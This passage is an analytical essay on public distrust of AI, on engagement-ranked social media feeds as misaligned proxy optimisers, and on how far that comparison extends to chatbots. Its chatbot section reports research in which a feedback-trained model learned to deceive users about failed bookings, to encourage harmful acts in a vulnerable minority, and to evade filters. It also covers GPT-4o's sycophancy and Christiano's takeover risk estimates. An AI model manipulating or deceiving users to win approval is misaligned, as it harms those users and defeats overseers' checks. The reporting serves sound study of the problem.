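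Still, the timing helps the case for carry-over. Most of the goodwill had gone before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots cannot have caused the loss. People had also turned against the internet industry, which includes social media, much more than against the computer industry. In 2015, Gallup found that Americans rated the internet industry third among business sectors, just behind restaurants and computers. By 2021, Gallup found that 35 percent viewed it positively and 40 percent negatively. The computer industry remained one of the best-liked, with 59 percent viewing it positively in 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*.

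### Distrust of the same companies and founders

The simplest explanation is that people who distrust social media companies could also distrust the AI those companies make. If so, people should be warier of a chatbot from Meta than of an identical one from a company that runs no social network. Researchers could test this by showing people the same chatbot under different company names.

Surveys come fairly close to testing whether opinions of social media carry over to AI. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe wanted to know whether distrust of technology companies extended to their handling of AI. Facebook was the least trusted in their survey. Social media companies were also the least trusted of the bodies listed in *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023). Thirty-five percent of respondents trusted them overall, compared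 with 47 percent in Italy and 26 percent in the Netherlands.

TND's news report *Americans grow wary of AI in social media, express deepening distrust* says that Meta, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance had lower trust scores than OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in a survey by Axios and the Harris Poll. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, explained that people are cynical about companies "building AI on top of a platform that already Americans don't trust". But if people distrust Meta without extending that distrust to OpenAI, they distrust particular companies, and this should do little damage to the reputation of ChatGPT, which far more of them use than Meta's chatbot.

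Dislike of founders could spread further, because they are so often in the news. Pew Research Center has found that 54 percent of Americans view Elon Musk unfavourably and two-thirds view Mark Zuckerberg that way. Each man controls both a social network and a chatbot. Yet most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies in general to act in society's interests (Johnson, 2026, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*), and several of those leaders have never run a social network.

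Researchers who want to trace distrust from a company to its products need to ask the same people about both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this for AI, measuring trust in the industry separately from trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. Its score for trust in the industry averages answers to three questions, which cover trust in the companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Someone who remembers Facebook may doubt the companies' motives, while someone who fears unfriendly AI doubts their ability to control what they build. A person can easily have one of these doubts without the other, but the average combines them.

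More recent polling suggests that opinion of AI follows opinion of its makers more closely than it follows opinion of social media. In June 2026, 20 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, down from 32 percent in 2020, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. Republicans had more confidence in these companies than Democrats did. In YouGov's survey, Republicans were also 9 points less negative about AI, whereas the parties hardly differed over social media.

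This match between the parties' views doesn't show which opinion came first. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gallup respondents with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32 to 41 percent, a surge not found for any other institution that year. Complaints about social media were old by then and AI was constantly in the news, so some people may have come to distrust the companies because of AI. Low confidence in these companies is also part of a wider distrust of institutions. Average confidence in the 14 institutions that Gallup has followed since 1993, including Congress, banks and newspapers, was only 27 percent.

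### A ready-made list of harms

People have also learned from years of argument about social media which harms to look out for. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83 percent on personal privacy, 79 percent on children's development and 74 percent on political polarisation. All four are standard complaints about Facebook. Fewer people, 62 percent, were concerned about the job market. However, YouGov asked about "technology", so respondents may have been thinking of social media, chatbots or both.

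Many of the concerns on the list are older than Facebook, which began in 2004. In Pew's surveys from late 1998, 54 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that computers and technology were invading their privacy. More parents worried about what their children might see on television (35 percent) than on the internet (23 percent). Green (2018) reports that Americans who thought the internet had been bad for society cited fake news, harm to children, crime and, less often, privacy. Social media may have strengthened these fears more than it created them.

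People could also have reached the same worries about AI independently, since AI systems can produce false news and collect personal data. It would be easier to tell whether people had carried over a worry from social media if the harm fitted feeds better than chatbots. Polarisation may be one such harm, because a feed chooses which political posts people see, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. If people expected AI to polarise politics as much as social media has, they would probably be carrying over that worry. A more direct test would remind a random half of a sample about the harms of social media and then ask everyone about AI.

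People's opinions of social media can explain only part of their worries about AI. Jobs, the most common social worry in Second Raven's interviews, have little to do with Facebook. People can also judge AI by their own use of chatbots, and anyone who has noticed a made-up fact in a chatbot's answer has a reason for doubt unrelated to social media. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51 percent said they used AI for research, yet 76 percent thought they could trust the information it generates only some of the time or hardly ever.

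### Regret at having welcomed the last technology

People may also feel that they were too trusting of social media. In *Does the Internet make the world a better place?*, Jeffrey Cole reports that his centre at the University of Southern California has asked Americans since 1999–2000 whether communications technology has made the world a better place, a worse place or neither. The share answering "better" fell from 65 percent in 2000 to 51 percent in 2013 and 41 percent in 2023. Cole recalls that early users thought social media overwhelmingly positive because it helped them keep up with family and find old friends. He attributes the later disappointment to lost privacy, scams, bullying, misinformation and compulsive use.

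His reasons are plausible, but they are his own reading of the trend. The question has also changed. The first version mentioned the internet, pagers and cell phones, and by 2008 the researchers had dropped pagers and had to add social media and tablets, so some of the fall may reflect what people thought of social media and tablets.

Public support for rules is another sign of second thoughts about social media. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 194* (2026), 56 percent of adults supported banning under-16s from social media and 21 percent opposed it. Support for limiting minors' time on these sites had risen from 69 percent in 2023 to 78 percent.

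None of this shows that regret affects opinions of AI. To test whether it does, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare those who stopped liking social media with those who never liked it. If regret matters, the first group should be warier of AI even when both groups now think equally badly of social media.

Two findings suggest that regret over having welcomed social media explains little of the negative opinion of AI. Adults under 30 grew up with social media and had little chance to welcome it as something new, yet they are about as negative about AI as older adults. Gallup also found that users of recommender systems are more relaxed about AI than other people.

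### Reasons that have little to do with social media

Krugman gives lost trust in technology companies as one of several explanations, which he says can all be true at once. Some of the others fit the differences between groups better than social media does.

Fear for jobs could explain why young adults are mild about social media but harsh about AI. Few people ever expected social media to take their job. Young adults also have the longest careers ahead of them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported on a survey of young people in which nearly half expected AI to harm their careers.

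Krugman also argues that companies are forcing AI on people. Employers require staff to use it, partly because financial markets reward companies that adopt it quickly, and Google has put AI into its search engine without an option to turn it off. By contrast, people joined Facebook because their friends had, and those who disliked it could usually stay away, at least at first. If compulsion is the main grievance, AI is more like new office software that staff are required to use than like Facebook.

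Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, give people a local reason to object. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans said they would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14 percent said they would support it. Two-thirds of Democrats were opposed, compared with half of Republicans. In YouGov's survey, 75 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment. For its effect on economic inequality, the figures were 70 and 44 percent. These gaps may help explain why Democrats are more negative than Republicans about AI but not about social media.

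The AI industry itself has also frightened people. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within one to five years. Krugman thinks AI companies made such predictions to impress investors and scare businesses into buying. He gives no direct evidence of that motive, and an executive might give the same warning because he believed it.

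The explanation that Amodei's warning frightened people fits poorly with the idea that they see AI as another Facebook. Facebook's executives promised to bring people together, and many users concluded that they should not have believed them. If Amodei's warning frightened people, they must have believed at least some of what a technology company told them.

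## In what sense a social media feed is a misaligned system

A social media feed is misaligned if what it optimises differs from what people want from it, so people can dislike Facebook without its feed being misaligned. Researchers know fairly well what feeds optimise, but it is harder to establish what people want from them, partly because a company, its users and the rest of society may want different things from the same feed.

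### How a feed ranks posts

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan pieced together how Facebook ranked posts, using the company's own descriptions and the documents that Frances Haugen copied. Other large platforms use much the same logic.

The software begins by gathering candidates. It narrows everything a person could see to a few hundred posts, which on Facebook came mainly from friends and from pages the person followed. For each candidate it then estimates the probability that this person will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on, judging by how similar people have treated similar posts. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that Facebook's staff set by hand for each kind of action, and adds up the results. It adjusts the total for how close the person is to whoever posted. Finally it sorts the posts by score, with some changes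 so that one prolific friend does not fill the screen. Leaving out those last changes, the formula is:

score = closeness × [weight(like) × P(like) + weight(comment) × P(comment) + weight(reshare) × P(reshare) + …]

Here P(like) is the estimated probability that the person will like the post, and likewise for the other actions.

In 2018 Facebook adopted a version of this score called "meaningful social interactions". The stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. A reshare now counted 30 times as much as a like, and comments were in the same category as reshares. Suppose that a comment also counts 30 times as much as a like, and that of two equally close friends, one has posted a holiday photo and the other has started a political quarrel. The probabilities below are invented.

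| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.10 |
| Political quarrel | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.05 + 1.80 + 0.90 = 2.75 |

(Real probabilities are usually lower. On most platforms, according to Narayanan, people engage with less than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them.)

This person is four times as likely to like the photo as the quarrel, but the quarrel ranks first in the feed. If all three actions counted equally, the photo would score 0.23 and the quarrel 0.14. The formula has no term for anger or politics. The quarrel ranks first because people reply to it, and a comment that condemns a post adds as much to this score as one that praises it.

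In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The following year it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high. In the example, if comments still count 30, the quarrel still scores higher, by about 1.9 to 0.8. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments, and he says Fox News had long done so on purpose. He can't confirm it because few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020.

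The engineers know that engagement is a proxy. A platform company may want advertising revenue, contented users who keep coming back, and perhaps some civic benefit. It can't measure how one post affects any of these, but it can see at once whether someone commented. Some proxies are worse than others. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with sexualised thumbnails, and then switched to the time people spent watching.

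Facebook also tried to measure the gap directly by asking users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". By early 2021 it had trained software to recognise each kind. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be the kind users considered bad. When Facebook demoted those posts, people opened the app less often, so the company adopted a weaker version of the change. The failure was not purely technical, because Facebook could have brought the ranking closer to its users' own judgement than it did.

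### Russell's argument from feeds to superintelligence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, used social media feeds as an example of a wider danger. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he argues that present troubles with AI, including Facebook's, arise when systems optimise one easily described quantity instead of the full range of human values, and that future superintelligent systems will have the same problem. The technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin later made a similar comparison when they called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI.

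Russell's remedy is for machines to treat what people tell them as evidence of what they want, rather than as the goal itself. A robot that is unsure of its owner's wishes has reason to ask before doing anything drastic. It also has reason to accept being switched off, because an owner who reaches for the switch suggests that the robot has misunderstood those wishes. A feed built on this principle would treat a click as evidence of what someone values, and as weak evidence if that person later regretted the time they spent on the feed.

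Russell also makes the stronger claim that a feed can do better by its own measure if it changes its users. It is easier to pick posts that people will click on if their tastes are predictable, and Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable than moderates. A program that learns by trial and error which sequence of posts brings the most clicks could therefore learn to make people more extreme. Nobody would have to intend this, and the program would need no concept of politics. Such a feed would be much closer to unfriendly AI than one that merely ranks posts badly, because it would change people to make its goal easier to reach.

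But a wrong proxy leads a program to change people only if the program is also rewarded for clicks that come weeks or months later. The ranking that Narayanan describes estimates what a person will do with each post now and doesn't account for what the person will be like next year.

The company's engineers could produce the same result more slowly. They test changes on random groups of users and can keep whatever makes people open the app more often, so a change that happened to make users more predictable might survive. But most of these tests are too short to detect slow effects. In one of the rare long tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. If a company can miss a slow effect on its own traffic, it is not well placed to reshape its users' characters, even by accident.

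The blogger behind Slate Star Codex agrees with Russell about superintelligence but is uneasy about supporting the case with present-day harms. He cites studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, though he has heard that earlier versions of the software were worse. He asks whether anyone will believe AI researchers about the larger danger if they endorse every alarm about existing technology and some prove false.

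His objection is mostly about credibility. A powerful system with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if no feed had ever radicalised anyone. But someone who accepts Russell's conclusion *because* of what feeds have supposedly done to politics has a reason to reconsider if feeds turn out to have had little effect.

### Why a partial goal can work well and then do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two of Russell's colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, give the argument a mathematical form. They compare the designers of AI systems to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved, because his wish covered only part of what he wanted.

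In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so past a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

Their own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

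Suppose, for a simple calculation, that the two attributes in the proxy always have equal values, as do the two outside it, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The feed starts in chronological order, with high diversity and well-being but little revenue.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
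| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves at every step, while utility improves at first and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own calculations whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy. A company could therefore have years of evidence that its ranking made people better off and still be wrong to optimize it further.

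Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world too much in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of utility *u*, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* must form a compact set, which here means that they do not stretch off to infinity. Diminishing returns can ensure this, for example when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses as it grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, completely optimising any fixed proxy that rises with each of its attributes will eventually push utility below *u*, however low *u* is.

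The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least *u*. Reducing an attribute that the proxy leaves out frees resources to raise one that it includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth *u* or more, so a system that maximizes the proxy must end up in a state worth less than *u*. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because the limit is on the squares of the attributes, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

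Even a slightly wrong goal can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system can either stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. The goal gives a large reward, but after reaching it the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. If the proxy wrongly gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward, the system gets the most proxy reward by staying at the stepping stone indefinitely. Engagement might be this kind of stepping stone, since people usually have to look at a post before they can get anything worthwhile from it.

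These results do not show that any real feed has passed the point where it starts to do harm. The theorem assumes the robot optimises the same proxy without limit, whereas Facebook has changed its ranking weights, its predictions are poor and its users can leave. The model also counts advertising revenue as a benefit, which makes sense for a company. Users gain little from that revenue, so they would want the optimisation to stop sooner than the company would.

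Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in the model. One is to keep the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For a feed, this would mean raising revenue while holding diversity and well-being constant, which is hard for a company that can't measure well-being.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The designer chooses the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, lets the robot improve them for a short time, and then chooses again. In the table, the designer would start with revenue and engagement quality, which are scarce, and stop when all four attributes reached 5. Utility is sure to rise throughout if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for the designer to keep up. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

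Facebook did update its proxy, in 2018 and again in 2020. By Narayanan's account, both changes may have made things worse, which suggests that updating does little good if the designers can't see what they are neglecting. The proof also assumes that the designer can still change the goal. Facebook's feed met that condition, since ranking software does nothing to stop an engineer from editing its weights.

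### Whether users want what the ranking picks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a company that sincerely wanted to please its users could still build a feed that they wished they had spent less time on. Platforms infer what users want from what they do, and people often do things they regret. On this view, the most common explanation for bad feeds, that companies profit from attention and do not care whether users are happy, is incomplete.

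Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), tested whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

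The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

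Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People valued the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological list. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranking's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but by their own account it barely improved what they saw overall.

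This is good evidence of a gap between the proxy and what users want, but it does not show that people would be happier with no ranking, since the chronological list did slightly worse overall. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people who rate twenty tweets one by one may judge them differently from people who scroll past them.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem either. The researchers built a third list from the ten tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A feed that gave people what they asked for might satisfy them and still be bad for politics. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from,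 so they could not test what a platform might do with millions.

### Whether the ranking changes people

If feeds made people hostile or extreme, we might expect removing the ranking to help. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They moved a group of consenting users to chronological feeds and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking.

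People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate sources, but on both platforms they saw more untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues found no significant change over three months in how far apart people's political views were, how much they knew about politics, or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters compared with one's own). *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports similar results from three experiments with YouTube-style recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations had little effect on people's attitudes.

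But turning a ranking off may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) therefore also studied what happens when people turn it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

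Among those people, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, for example, rose from 33 to 41 percent. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on anyone's views. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after returning to a chronological feed. This could be why Guess and colleagues found no effect.

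The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure. It is also unclear whether the shift to the right is a case of misalignment. The ranking favoured conservative posts, but that could be a by-product of optimising engagement or the result of choices by the platform's owner, Elon Musk. A by-product is more likely, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured the right when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Musk bought the company.

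Affective polarisation did not change in either direction. Two other experiments did shift it by altering which posts the ranking favoured. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved such posts down some participants' feeds and added them to other participants' feeds. The changes to the feeds lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study, which *Science* published in 2025.

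On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which makes the effects sound larger than they are. The margins of error are also wide, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

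They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, ranking by engagement may spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts in general rather than the angriest ones. The results from Milli and colleagues suggest that the ranking favours anger more strongly, but they studied the site a year and a half earlier, and the ranking may have changed.

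Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), including Milli and Hadfield-Menell, ran a later, larger and much longer test of re-ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some versions promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that might appeal to both parties. One added news from reliable sources, and another added posts that defied political stereotypes.

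Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so a result this weak could be a fluke. But all five alternatives shifted polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

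Stray and colleagues also found that people with the alternative rankings spent about 20 seconds more per day on X, though 22 seconds less on Facebook. X's own ranking was apparently not the best available at holding attention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a relentless optimiser that has learned to reshape its users. People also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations. Less hostility may be better for society without being what users enjoy, in which case a feed can't be fully aligned with both.

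All these experiments could miss a large part of what feeds do, because they change what only a small fraction of users see. Narayanan points out that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and anyone with a chronological feed still sees what those politicians write. Stray and colleagues also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They expect the effects to be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, which is a reasonable guess that no experiment has tested.

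Russell's basic claim is well supported. Feeds optimise a proxy that differs measurably from what users say they want, and Facebook's own research found this too. The evidence that feeds have greatly changed people's politics is much weaker, since the measured effects are mostly small and several careful studies found none. These experiments did not measure whether users became more predictable, so his claim that feeds change people to make them more predictable remains a hypothesis.

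## How far the comparison holds for chatbots and AI agents

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin have done more than anyone else to persuade the public that the flaws of social media feeds are a warning about AI. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful product design. Both appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media that reached about 100 million people.

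### Social media as "first contact"

Harris made the comparison years before ChatGPT. In Stanford eCorner's *The End Game of AI* (2017), he recalled the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paper clips, and said something like it had already happened. He argued that companies had built "a runaway AI that's steering what two billion people's thoughts are", and that hardly anyone noticed because the companies called it a news feed.

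Harris and Raskin developed the idea in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript on Singju Post, Harris calls social media humanity's first contact with AI. He says the "fairly simple technology" behind a feed was enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, although its engineers only wanted to maximise engagement. Raskin calls this first contact "curation AI". In their account, language models are the second contact, or "creation AI".

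Harris and Raskin explain the harm with three rules. A new technology brings new responsibilities, as mass-produced cameras created the need for a right to privacy. If the technology confers power, it starts a race. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. Social media companies raced for attention while talking about connecting friends and helping small businesses find customers. Harris says those benefits were real, but people who looked only at them did not notice the race. He and Raskin expected language models to follow the same course.

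Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) state the conclusion more bluntly in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, writing that humanity lost its first contact with AI and must not lose the second. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the social media feed was a "little baby AI", misaligned with young people's mental health and with what democracies need. Raskin adds, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, that the feed couldn't make its own content.

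The argument predicts harm from a strong system based on harm from a weak one, so it depends on the weak system having done great harm. The experiments on feeds mostly found small effects. They may have missed effects on a whole society, but "breakdown of democracy" goes well beyond the evidence. The argument also depends on the strong system sharing the weak one's fault. For this, Harris and Raskin point mainly to the race between companies, not to how the software works. In 2023 they said it was a real concern that an AI smarter than people might grant a wish in some disastrous way, but that this was not the subject of their talk. By 2026 Harris was listing loss of control among the main dangers.

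In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, a blog post on the 2023 talk, Carrigan drily notes that the speakers manage to describe a race without discussing the political economy of the technology sector. The criticism is fair, because describing a race hardly explains who finances it or who profits. But Carrigan thinks they were right to stress intimacy, the feature that most separates a chatbot from a social media feed.

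### Chatbots that learn to please

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. The raters are usually paid, but companies can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. These thumbs-up ratings, like "likes" on Facebook, are free and plentiful but only loosely related to whether the answer helped the user.

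Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer optimises for these buttons. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers let the chatbot talk to these simulated users, trained it on the ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful habits in all four settings they tried:

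| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
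| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The advice setting comes closest to what Stuart Russell suspected feeds of doing. Simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot benefited from changing their behavior. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

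Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 percent would. The chatbot learned to identify those users from details of their background, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, and a company that looked only at average results would have missed the problem.

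Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding examples of safe behaviour barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

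Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to be exploitable. The result is best read as showing that ordinary training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, not how often it does. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which in theory should reward more patient manipulation, but the harm did not grow noticeably. They attribute this to unstable training.

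OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem among real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

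OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it went with the results. Facebook made a similar choice when it weakened a change that users thought improved their feed but that led them to open the app less often.

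OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster, however. By Sunday 27 April it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Narayanan's account of Facebook's ranking includes no correction nearly as fast.

### Advertising and companionship

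In 2023 a sceptic could have answered Harris and Raskin that ChatGPT carried no advertising. A subscriber who asks twice as many questions costs more to serve but pays no more, so a company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason than Facebook to maximise the time people spend on its product.

That answer is now much weaker. OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company says advertising helps it keep a free version available. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI was extending its advertising to 89 countries (OpenAI,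 *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several turns of conversation, and then runs an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Facebook has to infer from clicks that someone may be planning a move or a renovation, whereas people tell ChatGPT about such plans outright.

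The AI and Society Lab at Princeton, a group of social scientists, thinks the urgent alignment problem is that a few corporations will own machines that give advice, flattery and companionship to billions of people, and that the highest bidder may be able to buy the machines' powers of persuasion. It thinks the debate about superintelligence distracts from this problem. Companies already sell advertisements beside chatbots' answers. Training the answers to prolong the conversation is a different practice, which would fully reproduce the fault of the social media feed, but it is so far only a prediction based on companies' financial incentives.

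Companionship gives companies another reason to prolong conversations. Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* argues that most consumer chatbots are built to keep people talking by flattering them and asking nothing in return. In MIT Media Lab's 2025 podcast *Echo Chambers of One*, two researchers warn that companion chatbots that are always available and agreeable can make people emotionally dependent and withdrawn. Pew's figures imply that only about 4 percent of American adults seek companionship from chatbots, but Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to exploit an even smaller minority.

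### From high scores to agents

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback when he worked at OpenAI, and recently joined its board. In November 2026 he gave a series of lectures in Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also spoke. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men regard the method as a temporary fix. Training rewards a system for a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and more capable systems are learning other ways to get that score.

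This is the same problem the feed has, except that the proxy is a grade instead of a comment. The gap between proxy and purpose gives a feed a worse selection of posts, but Christiano thinks the same kind of gap in a capable agent could lead to a takeover. By this he means that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent.

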